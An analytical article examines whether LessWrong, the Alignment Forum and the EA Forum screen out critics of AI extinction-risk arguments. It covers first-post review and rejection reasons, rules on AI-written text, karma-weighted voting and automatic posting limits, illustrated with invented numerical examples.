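# Whether AI safety forums filter out outside critics of AI risk arguments

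## The forums, their critics and what filtering would mean

Arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe, developed largely on a few websites. Three of them, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), still host much of the detailed debate. Some observers say the forums turn away people who dispute these arguments or wear them down until they leave. Others point out that the forums have run contests with cash prizes for criticism and that users have voted some criticism to the top of the page.

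The question matters because influential people read these sites. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, claimed that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five big AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). Lightcone had a strong incentive to overstate its influence when asking for donations, but even a weaker version of the claim would make it important to know which objections these readers never see.

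### The three forums

LessWrong began as a site about reasoning. Between 2006 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote about 700 blog posts on the subject, known as the Sequences, and in 2009 he founded the forum for people who liked them. He also hoped that practice in rationality would help people think about AI, according to a footnote in LessWrong's *New User's Guide*. Its founders stopped maintaining the site around 2012, and by 2016 it was "basically dead", according to Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the funding site Manifund. The Lightcone team launched the present version in 2017.

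The people who run LessWrong take a side in the debate over AI risk. According to the guide for newcomers, the team's main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well. In 2025 Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, and worked on the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title gives its thesis. The fundraising appeal's writer thinks the scenario's timelines are too short. None of this shows that Lightcone's moderators treat opponents unfairly.

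The Alignment Forum is a companion site for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Lightcone built it so that newcomers could learn the field from public writing, because it says learning the field in 2017 was close to impossible without talking directly to a few core researchers. Eli Rose, a grantmaker whom Lightcone quotes, calls the two sites the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas.

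The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. It opened in 2014 and got a new codebase and a dedicated team in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports it. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Sarah Cheng (2026) announced that she had left as its head and handed it to Toby Tremlett. She put the staff time at a little over one and a half full-time posts in 2026, down from about five before the 2025 cuts.

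*What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025) says the forum's team wants people to feel free to criticise even what the community treats as common knowledge. Eighteen months later, Cheng wrote that she no longer trusted the community to correct itself well. She complained about hands-off management and about quarrels that draw the most activity and the worst comments, but she did not say that the forum suppresses doubts about AI.

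It is hard to determine how much of the discussion now concerns AI. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) counted LessWrong posts by topic. In 2021 none of the site's core topics exceeded 30% of posts, and from April 2022 AI pulled far ahead while the others held steady. That count shows when the change happened but is too old to give the current share. On the EA Forum, a newcomer who started the thread *Is EA half AI* found that at least 6 of the 11 threads on the front page concerned AI. A reply cited a 2024 survey in which 31% of people in effective altruism named AI risk as their top cause, against 29% for global poverty and health. One screenshot of the front page is weak evidence, but it fits what Matt Brooks found when he collected the forum's posts from 2024 and 2025 and produced a one-line summary for each month from January to August 2025. Six of the eight summaries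 mention AI. A language model did much of that analysis, so the summaries are only a rough guide to the forum's mood.

### The argument that critics dispute

AI risk arguments come in many versions. Most of them share something like these premises:

1. Developers will probably build AI systems that outperform people at planning, research, persuasion and most other work that confers power, perhaps within decades.
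2. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such systems the goals that people intend, and present methods may produce systems whose goals conflict with ours.
3. A capable system with conflicting goals would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and it might succeed.
4. The loss of control could be permanent, with no second attempt.
5. The chance of all this is high enough to justify work on it now, ahead of many other problems.

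Some versions replace the second premise with a person who builds a dangerous system on purpose. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks this is the strongest form of the argument, because a safety method does nothing against a builder who does not want safety. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) also catalogues the objections, many of which target a single premise. The objection that superintelligence is centuries away disputes the first premise. The objections that we can always turn the machine off, or that a drive for self-preservation appears only if somebody programs it in, dispute the third. The objection that something else is more important disputes only the fifth.

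In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what people in such disputes disagree about. They used a group of language models to break conversations from Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast into conclusions and supporting premises, and had two human coders check the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. They compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions in more than 9,000 pairs, and judged that 82% of the pairs were contradictory. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts.

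They illustrate this by comparing Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a prominent machine learning researcher. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. LeCun expects people to have their own AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also thinks gradual development leaves time to correct mistakes. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that an existential failure cannot be patched afterwards.

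Podcast guests are not forum members, and a model can be wrong when it reconstructs an unstated premise. But if the dispute does depend on forecasts and mechanisms, a forum that lost people with different technical training would lose contributions to it, not just a difference in taste.

### Who the critics are

The word "critic" covers people with very different views. The forums' defenders and detractors most often mean machine learning academics who doubt one or more premises of the AI risk arguments. Not all of them dismiss the risk. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, AI researchers gave a median probability of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. AlexChalk cited this figure in the EA Forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). A researcher who gives a 5% probability may not deny any of the premises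 outright, but may hold each of them less firmly than a typical LessWrong writer does.

AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power, tend to object to the framing. Some critics of this kind say the focus on extinction diverts attention from harms already under way. That objection disputes the fifth premise, but not necessarily the other four. Forum members who want to argue about those four may find it irrelevant, even though the critic considers it central.

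Sceptics of near-term general AI make a narrower objection, to the date in the first premise. *Invitation for bets*, a post on the EA Forum, offers to bet against any significant near-term automation of labour by large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and invites public dialogue. The offer was still open in July 2026.

Any of these positions may belong to an inside dissenter, an established member of a forum who disputes AI risk arguments, or to an outside critic, whose thinking was not shaped by the rationalist or effective altruist community. The difference affects how to read almost every example. An established member knows the vocabulary, has read the earlier rounds of the argument and often has friends among the people voting. When such a member's dissent is well received, we learn that forum members tolerate the conclusion, but much less about how they would treat a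 stranger who reached it in the language of another field.

Finally, some outsiders think the danger is greater than forum members do. Yampolskiy uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for one such critic, who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make AI safe, in practice or even in theory. The reception these critics get helps show what a forum filters for. A forum that selected for alarm would welcome them. If it turns them away as readily as it does optimists, the cause is more likely something the two groups share, such as an unfamiliar style, a poor argument, or a challenge to the research that members have chosen to do.

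### Where criticism can be lost

A criticism that should appear on a forum can be lost at four stages. The critic may never try to post, for lack of interest, time or professional reward. Moderators may turn the critic away at entry. On LessWrong, they check every new account's first post or comment before it goes live. Members may downvote the critic, which can lower the critic's karma (vote total) enough for the software to limit how often they can post. Finally, the critic may take part for a while and then leave.

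Different people act at each stage, and some leave much more evidence than others. LessWrong displays rejected submissions, without usernames, on a public page so that anyone can question the moderators' decisions. The EA Forum had no equivalent in July 2026, when Cheng argued for one. Any reader can see votes. But a professor who reads two threads, finds them strange and closes the browser leaves no record, and neither does a member who posts a little less each year. Most criticism may therefore disappear at a stage other than the best-documented one.

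Complaints about the forums often conflate a narrow claim, that moderators exclude critics, with a broad one, that the forums lose critics through some combination of staff decisions, votes, culture and outside incentives. Proof that every moderator was fair would refute the narrow claim but not the broad one. If an academic stays away because forum posts don't help their career, that is a loss to the forum but not evidence of censorship.

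Even if a forum does lose some criticism, the loss may be harmless. Every edited forum selects what it publishes, so the complaint has force only if a forum selects by conclusion, making criticism less likely to appear or survive than equally good agreement. Raw counts of rejections cannot settle this, because a moderator could reject hundreds of posts that contain no argument for or against extinction risk. Raemon reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that LessWrong was getting 10 to 20 new users a day who submitted an apparently AI-written account of having awakened some emergent, recursive process in a chatbot. At one post each, that is 300 to 600 submissions a month, compared with 748 posts on the whole site in November 2025.

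The harder cases are rules that set a standard of quality but may also favor one conclusion. LessWrong's guide says that newcomers may question positions commonly held on the site, but asks them to respond to the existing arguments when they do. It also warns that standards are particularly high for new users who write about AI. Taken at face value, these rules are about quality, and supporters of AI risk arguments must meet them too. But the existing arguments fill hundreds of long posts, many by people who accept the conclusion, and readers who were convinced by the posts are more likely to have finished them than readers who were annoyed by them. The rules can therefore burden critics more than supporters, even though they never mention conclusions. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether critics need to read the posts to make a good objection, and for some objections they plainly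 do.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

People who accuse the forums of insularity usually call them echo chambers. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that the term covers two different things. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps with no ill intent. Friends who get their news from one another form one without trying. The fault lies in the network, and every member may be intelligent and reliable.

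Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that leads its members to trust each other much more than outsiders, by discrediting outsiders and inflating insiders' credentials. Members must agree with a set of core beliefs, which include reasons to distrust outsiders. A person in a bubble who finally meets an opponent has no prior reason to dismiss him, whereas a person in an echo chamber has already been taught that such people are ignorant, dishonest or corrupt. Nguyen adds that a community can be both a bubble and an echo chamber, to varying degrees.

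Bubbles and echo chambers call for different remedies. New arguments can end a bubble, because its members have merely missed them. In an echo chamber, hearing those arguments may strengthen members' beliefs, since they expected outsiders to talk like that. Reprinting outside criticism or inviting the critics should therefore help if the forums have mainly omitted such criticism, but it may do little if members have learned to discount the critics in advance.

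Yampolskiy's survey of sceptics suggests what advance discounting could look like in this field. He sorts them into groups such as non-experts, experts in the wrong subject, people ignorant of the literature and people with a financial interest, and he compares denying AI risk to denying climate change. He also calls sceptics very smart, ethical people, and he documents a good deal of abuse from their side, including "crypto-religious" and "mental masturbation". Some of his charges may be true of some critics, and it is fair to point out a conflict of interest. But the charges contribute to an echo chamber when readers use them instead of answering the critics' arguments. One author's paper cannot show that forum members do this. Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber also requires agreement to be a condition of membership, and LessWrong's written rules set no such condition.

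A bubble alone would be enough to distort judgement. Nguyen gives the example of someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted peers because they share that belief. Their agreement is then very little evidence that they are right, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because he selected them for it. Similarly, agreement on a forum about AI risk is weaker evidence the more the forum gained and kept its members because they agreed. This is true whether moderators or voters filtered out critics or the critics chose to stay away.

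## How first posts are reviewed and rejected

If a software engineer with no ties to the rationalist community writes a first post on LessWrong arguing that superintelligence is impossible, other users won't see it until a moderator approves it. In a notice that newcomers see as they write, the moderators compare a first post to a university application. They ask for a clear introduction and probabilistic reasoning, and repeat what the newcomers' guide says about existing arguments and writing on AI.

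A moderator who rejects a post selects one or more standard reasons, according to the LessWrong team's *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023). The writer receives a longer explanation of each reason, and moderators often add a note. The rejected text then goes into the public log. A writer who disagrees can message the staff, raise the case in the monthly open thread, or write a post about moderation policy. The team argued that newcomers should feel freer to post under this system, because a quick rejection from one moderator hurts less than downvotes from a crowd.

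The log contains a post much like the engineer's. A self-described layman asked for arguments or links on whether computational irreducibility rules out superintelligence or at least severely limits it. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run it step by step. A moderator rejected the post and asked for the strongest arguments in the opening paragraph, so that staff could judge more easily whether it added anything new. The moderator was objecting to the post's form, and a newcomer worried about extinction could have received the same objection to an equally tentative post.

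### The reasons most likely to catch outsiders

Moderators reject a post for "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" when it falls short of what they call a pretty high bar. ("101" means introductory.) They look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence, or a contribution to earlier discussion. Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as new on a site where people have argued about AI for years. A machine learning professor, for example, might make a point that is new to colleagues but that moderators have seen many times.

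Moderators can reject a first post for "not addressing relevant prior discussion", by which they mean discussion that much of the LessWrong audience already knows. A supporter who has read only LessWrong can therefore pass where a critic who has read every journal article on the question fails. Moderators also use this reason for posts that attack a position without making clear who holds it, which is a fair complaint against much popular writing on AI risk.

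A third reason for rejection is "Missing some rationality basics", which include making predictions, defining terms clearly and expressing uncertainty in numbers. Forecasters and many economists already write this way, but a historian or an ethicist may argue carefully without doing any of it.

The rejection reason most likely to affect academics who already write for the public is "Somewhat offtopic crosspost". Moderators sometimes use it to reject crossposted blog posts that don't seem to have been written for LessWrong readers. They suggest adding an introduction for those readers or rewriting the piece to aim more at truth than at persuasion. In a later rejection message, moderators also advise newcomers to make their strongest argument briefly instead of submitting a long, comprehensive essay, and acknowledge that this differs from common academic norms.

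In a comment under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), a LessWrong moderator drafted a reply to people who think AI risk is nonsense. The moderator wrote that someone new to the idea may reasonably suspect it is crazy, but that so many people have already said so that repeating it adds nothing. Under the draft reply, sceptics would be welcome to publish that view elsewhere, but would have to engage with the arguments themselves to take part on LessWrong.

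The same moderator would be "fairly excited" by a critic who refuted particular claims in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's essay listing reasons to expect disaster. But the moderator warned that no single refutation would settle the debate, because many of the arguments describe separate routes to catastrophe. Ruling out one route makes the problem easier but leaves the others open. This position is coherent, but it means a short first post can at best dispute one part of the case.

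### The surge of 2023

Until early 2023, LessWrong's moderators approved most posts that were earnest and tolerably written. They often approved even posts they thought were bad, then downvoted them and left other members to deal with them. Then public interest in AI brought a rush of new users. After *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky in March 2023 calling for a halt to advanced AI development, some people joined and told existing members that they belonged to a doomsday cult.

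The team decided that voting no longer dealt with bad posts well enough, because each one wasted several readers' time before it was voted down and could still turn up in search results afterwards. For a couple of weeks in April 2023, moderators rejected about nine comments a day under the new check. Only two or three comments a day from newish users met the standard, so moderators rejected at least three-quarters of those they judged. They also rejected a few posts a day.

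The moderators knew that a higher bar would exclude some good writing. One of them compared the job to a classification test, in which a stricter threshold keeps out more bad posts but also more good ones, and the best threshold depends on how many newcomers arrive. Based on the April figures, even if only one rejection in twenty was a mistake, moderators would have rejected about one good comment and accepted five every two days, turning away roughly 15% of the good comments.

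Lack of time also affects how closely moderators read. On the EA Forum, one newcomer described submitting a proposal for measuring whether an AI is aligned. The writer added detail after the first round of feedback and simplified the text after the second. A moderator then explained that his policy was not to read the post in enough detail to judge it, and that he did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer complained in an open thread and, by this account, was banned. The writer blamed gatekeeping and an echo chamber, but a reader on the EA Forum also found the rejected post very hard to follow, and the writer accepted some of that criticism. The account gives one side of one dispute, and the newcomer was trying to help with alignment, not to dispute the danger. Still, it shows how a reviewer short of time can reject a text without deciding whether its idea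 is wrong.

### AI-written text in 2025 and 2026

Language models have since made it much easier to submit a long essay. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) allowed established members to use AI as a writing assistant if they added significant value, checked everything and spent at least one minute per 50 words. It did not allow first-time writers to submit any AI text.

The LessWrong team revised its rules on AI-written text in early 2026. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the team admitted that it had enforced the old rule mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones. Writers must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. Software rejects a post if the rest of it scores too high on a test for AI writing. This check now applies to established members as well as newcomers, and the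 team planned to lower the score that triggers rejection. The quality standard for newcomers did not change, and a new user's post will probably not be approved if it is mostly labelled AI text.

The change means insiders and outsiders are treated more alike, but being known to the moderators still helps. Neel Nanda, a well-known alignment researcher, asked about several popular posts that he had dictated and a model had redrafted. Moderators looked at the posts and told him they were fine. Their detector had also scored the posts at zero, so the same text from a stranger would have passed the automatic check. But a moderator would still have had to approve the stranger's post, and one moderator said in that discussion that he did not trust "the daily deluge of new users" to judge whether they stood behind what a model had written for them.

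None of these rules refers to views on AI risk. They could still exclude a critic with weak English who uses a model to translate an argument, because text that a model has substantially rewritten counts as AI text even if the ideas are the critic's own.

Rejection figures for 2025 and 2026 are partial. Raemon's count covers only posts about awakened chatbots. Around the time of the 2026 change, a user searched the log and found about a dozen posts that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing in six months. Software made the vast majority of rejections for AI writing. The same user counted 507 posts that appeared on the site in February.

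### The two neighbouring forums

The EA Forum also checks each new member's first post or comment, but for a narrower purpose. Its staff described the check as a measure against spam in a guide that was current in early 2022. They told newcomers that most people overestimate how strict the forum is, and that they would rather see an idea presented imperfectly than not see it at all. Staff can still move a weak post off the front page, which means few people will find it. Practice may have tightened since, but outsiders cannot tell because there is no public log of rejections. An outside critic can probably get a first post accepted more easily on the EA Forum than on LessWrong, but would have less evidence to point to if it were rejected.

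The Alignment Forum is stricter than either, because only members can post on it directly. Anyone else must post on LessWrong and hope that a member or moderator copies the post over. In 2021 a machine learning researcher complained that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the forum, and that nobody had answered his application. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that staff did not respond to applications and almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work that they considered good, a bar the researcher did not meet. Habryka added that the moderators might have a blind spot about the researcher's specialty, the study of what happens inside AI models, because much of that work appeared in computer science venues that they did not follow closely.

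Habryka compared Alignment Forum membership to a seat on a journal's editorial board and argued that submitting through LessWrong was easier than submitting to a journal. He offered to tell anyone who asked, within a day, whether a post would be accepted to the Alignment Forum, and was then getting one or two such requests a month. That makes the forum less closed than it looks. But membership requires a record of good alignment research, which someone who thinks alignment is a confused or premature problem has little reason to build. The rule suits people who share a research problem, and it makes the Alignment Forum a bad place to look for disagreement about whether the problem exists.

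### Method or conclusion

LessWrong's moderators say they judge how people reason, not what they conclude. In April 2024, Habryka wrote that he tries hard to keep his disagreement with people's views out of his moderation decisions, and that he believes he sets a higher standard for restricting those who disagree with him. He does feel free to judge the methods and abstract principles by which people reach their views. He sees his job as protecting the site's shared way of reasoning, not enforcing his own beliefs, and he asked members to complain if moderators punished an opinion that someone had reached by sane principles. He was defending limits and bans on people who were already posting, but the moderators had drafted a similar promise for rejected newcomers in 2023.

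Their working notes give this defence some support. Under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the moderator who drafted the reply to sceptics also listed other common failures. One was the naive plan to make AI safe, such as giving it an instruction in plain English without explaining how to make a system follow it. Another was the argument that alignment is doomed, which the moderator did not strongly disagree with but found poorly argued in these posts. A reviewer who wanted only to protect a conclusion would have been more lenient with them.

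Moderators cannot always judge a post's method separately from its conclusion, though, because some critics object to the method itself. They may think that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented event, and that numbers give guesses a false authority. If moderators require newcomers to express uncertainty in numbers, these critics must either break the rule to state their objection or follow it and concede the point. A fair moderator could recognise the objection as a serious argument and make an exception, but a hurried one could reject the post for missing the basics.

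The site's foundations also include beliefs about the world, in addition to rules of reasoning. When the team announced the new regime, it said that LessWrong treats some issues as more settled than the rest of the internet does, so that members can move on to harder ones. It also asked which "philosophical and/or empirical foundations" members could take for granted. If moderators treat a premise of the AI risk argument as one of these foundations, a critic who disputes it seems to lack background knowledge rather than to disagree.

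Moderators' discretion can also introduce bias even when they are sincere. One standard reason for rejection is that a post's premises lack justification or its inferences don't seem to follow. A reader who already accepts a conclusion can often fill in a missing step without noticing, but would see the same gap at once in an argument for the opposite view. Habryka's effort to set a higher standard for restricting opponents might correct for this or overcorrect. Only a comparison of actual decisions could show which, since he is reporting on his own fairness.

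### Whether required reading can be neutral

The case for requiring some familiarity is strong. Moderators see the same objections constantly. One commenter on the 2023 policy cited the claims that we can just unplug a dangerous computer and that the "no free lunch" theorems rule out general intelligence. (These theorems show that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem.) The commenter said members had already spent hundreds or thousands of hours on such points. If every newcomer could restart these debates, experienced members would either spend all their time answering beginners or stop answering. Critics who know the usual reply can also make better criticisms, because they can directly address what is wrong with it. The moderators' draft advice was to attack people's reasons for a common belief, not just the belief.

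The moderators put LessWrong's core readings at over half a million words, more than thirty hours at an ordinary reading pace. For a newcomer whose post on AI had fallen short, the moderator who drafted the advice suggested about 16 hours of background reading and four hours of thinking. The moderator was content to lose people who seemed confused and would not put in that time. Twenty hours is a lot to ask of a professor who has one objection and could spend the time on a paper, though it is little to ask of someone who wants a career in AI safety.

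The moderator's reading list included no outside critics. The moderator recommended an introduction to superintelligence by Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the community, and said newcomers should also know two standard ideas: that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that very different goals give a system similar reasons to acquire power and resources (instrumental convergence). The last two recommendations were Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and a response by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about a good deal but takes the danger seriously. The list therefore contains a real dispute, but between people who share most of the premises.

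A more even-handed rule would apply to both sides. A sceptic who disputes instrumental convergence should cite a good statement of it and answer the obvious reply, and a supporter who relies on it should do the same for a good published objection. This would require much less of critics than a reading course does and still prevent most of the repetition. LessWrong's moderators come close to the first half of this rule when they tell writers, in their rejection reasons, that linking to an existing post is a great way to show familiarity. The rejection reasons do not require supporters to know what outsiders have written, so the burden still falls mainly on critics.

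### What rejection rates can show

Imagine that LessWrong receives 100 first posts that dispute AI risk arguments and 100 that support them. Moderators reject 80 of the sceptical posts and 60 of the sympathetic ones. The gap looks like bias, but whether it is depends on how many posts in each group deserved to appear. Suppose that every post the moderators accepted was good enough:

| | Sceptical | Sympathetic |
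|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected | 80 | 60 |
| Accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Good posts lost, if 20 sceptical and 40 sympathetic posts met the bar | 0 | 0 |
| Good posts lost, if 40 in each group met the bar | 20 | 0 |

Rejection rates alone cannot show whether moderators treat sceptical and sympathetic first posts equally. Suppose moderators accept 20 sceptical posts and 40 sympathetic ones. If only those posts met the bar, moderators applied it equally to both groups. If 40 posts in each group met it, moderators rejected half the good sceptical posts and none of the good sympathetic ones, yet the rejection rates would be the same. The bar itself may also be at fault. If only 20 sceptical posts met it because it required knowledge of the forum's own writings, moderators could apply it perfectly and still reject sound objections.

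To find out which case is closer to the truth, someone would have to judge the quality of posts independently of the moderators. This is possible on LessWrong because the log shows rejected posts and the site shows accepted ones. Judges with different views on AI risk could rate a mixed sample without knowing which posts had passed, but nobody appears to have done this.

The 20 or so rejected items visible on LessWrong's moderation page in the summer of 2024 give a rough idea of what moderators turn away. One writer asked, apparently twice, which books to take to a desert island. Others promoted a software testing tool, proposed a "Quantum Web Hypothesis" or simply praised the post they were answering. One commenter dismissed AI as a program that wastes electricity and water and produces nothing. Another declared alignment logically impossible, a more pessimistic view than most members hold,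 and a third wrote in Russian that the singularity had begun and people needed ways to resist AI. None of these items developed a serious argument against AI risk. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate and predates the surge in AI-written essays, but it gives no sign that moderators were mainly rejecting capable sceptics.

A forum can lose good newcomers even if its moderators treat every opinion alike, as Wikipedia's history suggests. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), by Aaron Halfaker and colleagues, traced a years-long fall in the number of active Wikipedia editors to newcomers who did not stay. The main causes it identified included stricter quality control and the software that editors used to reject contributions. Wikipedia had adopted both to cope with rapid growth. LessWrong tightened its review for the same reason and now also uses software to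 reject some posts. Unlike Wikipedia, it sends writers an explanation, and a discussion site can manage with far fewer contributors than an encyclopedia. The study also covered newcomers in general, not specifically those with unpopular opinions. Its result is a reason to ask how many people try again after LessWrong rejects their first post, which the log of rejected texts does not show.

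## How votes turn into limits on posting

After a newcomer's first post or comment passes review, its reception depends mostly on other members. Their votes automatically affect how many people see it and how soon the writer can post again.

A reader who disagrees with a comment may downvote it, which lowers the comment's score and the writer's karma. The forum's software ranks low-scoring posts and comments below others and collapses heavily downvoted comments, so fewer people read them. If the writer's karma falls far enough, the software also limits how often the writer can post or comment.

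An early vote can change a post's final score, at least on Reddit. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), researchers randomly upvoted some posts, downvoted others and left a control group alone. Excluding the top 1% of posts, the upvoted posts ended with significantly higher scores than the control group and the downvoted ones with significantly lower scores. The evidence from LessWrong is much weaker. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern informally tested whether a mindless positive or negative first comment swayed an article's score. He found a medium-to-large effect, but the data did not fit the distribution his test assumed, so he warned that there might be no effect.

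### What a vote is worth

On LessWrong, a normal vote is worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma, according to a page on vote strength by jimrandomh and others. Members can cast a strong vote by holding the button down. A new member's strong vote is worth one point, but a member with 1,000 karma can add or remove six points, and a member with 10,000 can add or remove nine. The maximum is 16 points, at 500,000 karma. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same figures.

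In the discussion under *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one commenter was alarmed that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Another pointed out that no one on the EA Forum had even 25,000 karma at the time, so the heaviest vote anyone could cast was nine points. Canceling one such vote still takes nine brand-new members.

Supporters of weighted votes say they protect a forum from crowds. A LessWrong developer argued that on most of the internet, whoever turns up when a topic becomes popular dominates the voting. Without weighted votes, the members who joined in 2023 to tell LessWrong that it was a doomsday cult could have dominated the voting there. But weighted votes also let a few experienced members outvote a larger number of people who like a comment. One EA Forum member complained that a couple of heavy downvotes can push a reasonable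 comment far down a thread on animal welfare.

Another member proposed counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong. Downvotes of nine, eight and seven points would then count as nine, two and two, for a total of 13 instead of 24. Under the same proposal, the forum would hide a comment only if more people had voted against it than for it.

An outside critic starts with no karma, which members earn from other members' votes. Karma brings voting power, so that power tends to go to people whose writing existing members like. It also goes to people who have written a great deal, including some dissenting members.

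### An invented example

Suppose 30 people read a comment arguing that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Twenty-one disagree and nine agree. A third of each group votes according to whether they agree, and nobody else votes, so the comment gets seven downvotes and three upvotes. If all votes count equally, its score is −4. The score would be the same whether the comment was brilliant or foolish, because these voters didn't consider quality. A comment supporting the majority view would have got +4 from the same readers.

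Now suppose the other 20 readers vote only on quality, and ten of them upvote the comment because it is very good. The sceptical comment rises to +6, while an equally good comment on the other side gets +14. Opinion voting leaves the sceptical comment eight points behind an equally good comment on the majority side, whatever their quality. A very good sceptical comment can still get a positive score, but a mediocre one ends up below zero while an equally mediocre comment on the majority side ends up above zero.

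Weighted votes can change the original score of −4 a great deal:

| Who votes | Points against | Points for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's vote is worth one point | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Each downvoter has 1,000 karma; upvoters have less | 14 | 3 | −11 |
| Two downvoters cast nine-point strong votes | 23 | 3 | −20 |
| One upvoter casts a nine-point strong vote | 7 | 11 | +4 |

Weighting can help or hurt the minority. One experienced member who thinks the comment deserves a hearing can outweigh seven ordinary downvotes. But if experienced members mostly share the majority view and vote according to whether they agree, weighting lowers the sceptic's score.

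The result depends on how many readers vote based on whether they agree with a comment, and the one-in-three figure is invented. If everyone who disagreed with a good comment voted only on its quality, the eight-point gap would disappear.

### The automatic limits

In the spring of 2023, LessWrong's moderators looked for weak contributors partly by hand. If a fairly new member's last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma, a moderator read them and could limit the member to one comment a day. The average included the one point that new members automatically give their own comments, so someone whose comments drew no votes from others would average one point, which was low enough to prompt a review.

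The team then automated much of this work. Raemon, in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, described the system he had designed and listed the rules as they stood in January 2025. The software looks at a member's total karma and at recent karma, which is the net score of the member's last 20 posts and comments without the member's own votes. For most of the stricter limits it also counts how many different people have downvoted the member's recent writing, so that one angry reader cannot trigger them alone. These are the main limits on comments:

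| Member's karma | Downvoters required | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | None | 3 comments a day |
| Total −1 or lower | None | 1 comment a day |
| Recent 1 or lower, with a total below 2,000 | None | 3 comments a day |
| Recent −1 or lower | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent −5 or lower | 4 | 1 comment a day |
| Recent −15 or lower, with a total of 500 or less | 4 | 1 comment every 3 days |
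| Past month −30 or lower, with a total of −1 or lower | 5 | 1 comment a week |

Similar rules limit posts, from two a week for newcomers to one every four weeks for members with very low scores. It isn't entirely clear how the rules apply to established members. According to a note in Raemon's text, the escalating limits apply only to people with negative total karma, but several of the limits he lists don't include that condition.

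Roughly these rules still appear to be in force. A member who ran into a limit about a year after the January 2025 update first thought the list was out of date. The likely cause, which the member then found on LessWrong's moderation page, was a cap of three comments a day for anyone whose last 20 contributions had earned less than two points in total. The published list has the same threshold, though it exempts members with 2,000 karma or more.

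If the sceptic in the invented example were a newcomer with no other karma, they would fall to −4 and could write only one comment a day, even under their own post, where a dozen people might be waiting for replies. If they were an established member whose other 19 recent comments had earned 15 points, their recent karma would be 11 with equal votes, and no limit would apply. With the two strong downvotes it would be −5, and under the rules as listed they could write one comment a day.

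The 20-item window is harsher on occasional contributors than on regular ones. A regular may write 20 comments in a week, enough to push a downvoted comment out of the window. For a professor who comments twice a month, the same comment would count for most of a year. One member with a slow-down limit said that their last 20 comments went back months, so they were already commenting too rarely for the limit to slow them much.

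In August 2025 the EA Forum replaced its own automatic limits with LessWrong's, mainly because more newcomers were posting a lot of poor AI-generated text. One member worried that the rules could nearly ban people with unpopular views. He suggested applying a limit only if about two-thirds of the votes were negative, and having a moderator review cases involving established members. The staff said they would consider this when they had more data. Meanwhile, a newcomer to the EA Forum had complained of waiting at least five days to publish a post because of negative karma. The newcomer said most of the downvotes were for a comment about the irony of debating rights for AI while people still contest basic human rights. Many AI ethics researchers hold a similar view, but it is unclear from the complaint whether readers objected to the opinion or to the way the newcomer put it.

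### Whether the software catches the wrong people

Raemon expected the objection that members get downvoted just for disagreeing with the consensus. He wrote that he would be quite worried if this happened a lot. He thought it happened sometimes but was not usually the real reason for the downvotes. In his experience, people who complained about it had mostly argued badly or repeated old points without answering the standard replies. He also thought members were reluctant to downvote and that most comments got no votes.

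Raemon thought that good posts and comments typically do well whichever side they take, and that good contrarian ones often do very well. He thought poor ones typically get somewhat upvoted if they agree with the consensus and somewhat downvoted if they don't. He regarded the downvotes as basically correct and accepted that people could fairly question the upvotes. If his description is right, votes do filter criticism, but mainly when it is mediocre. The invented example leads to the same conclusion, since a fixed penalty for disagreement makes little difference to an excellent comment.

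Such a filter can still do harm. Newcomers rarely do their best writing for an unfamiliar audience, and a member whose mediocre first comment gets upvotes has more reason to write a second.

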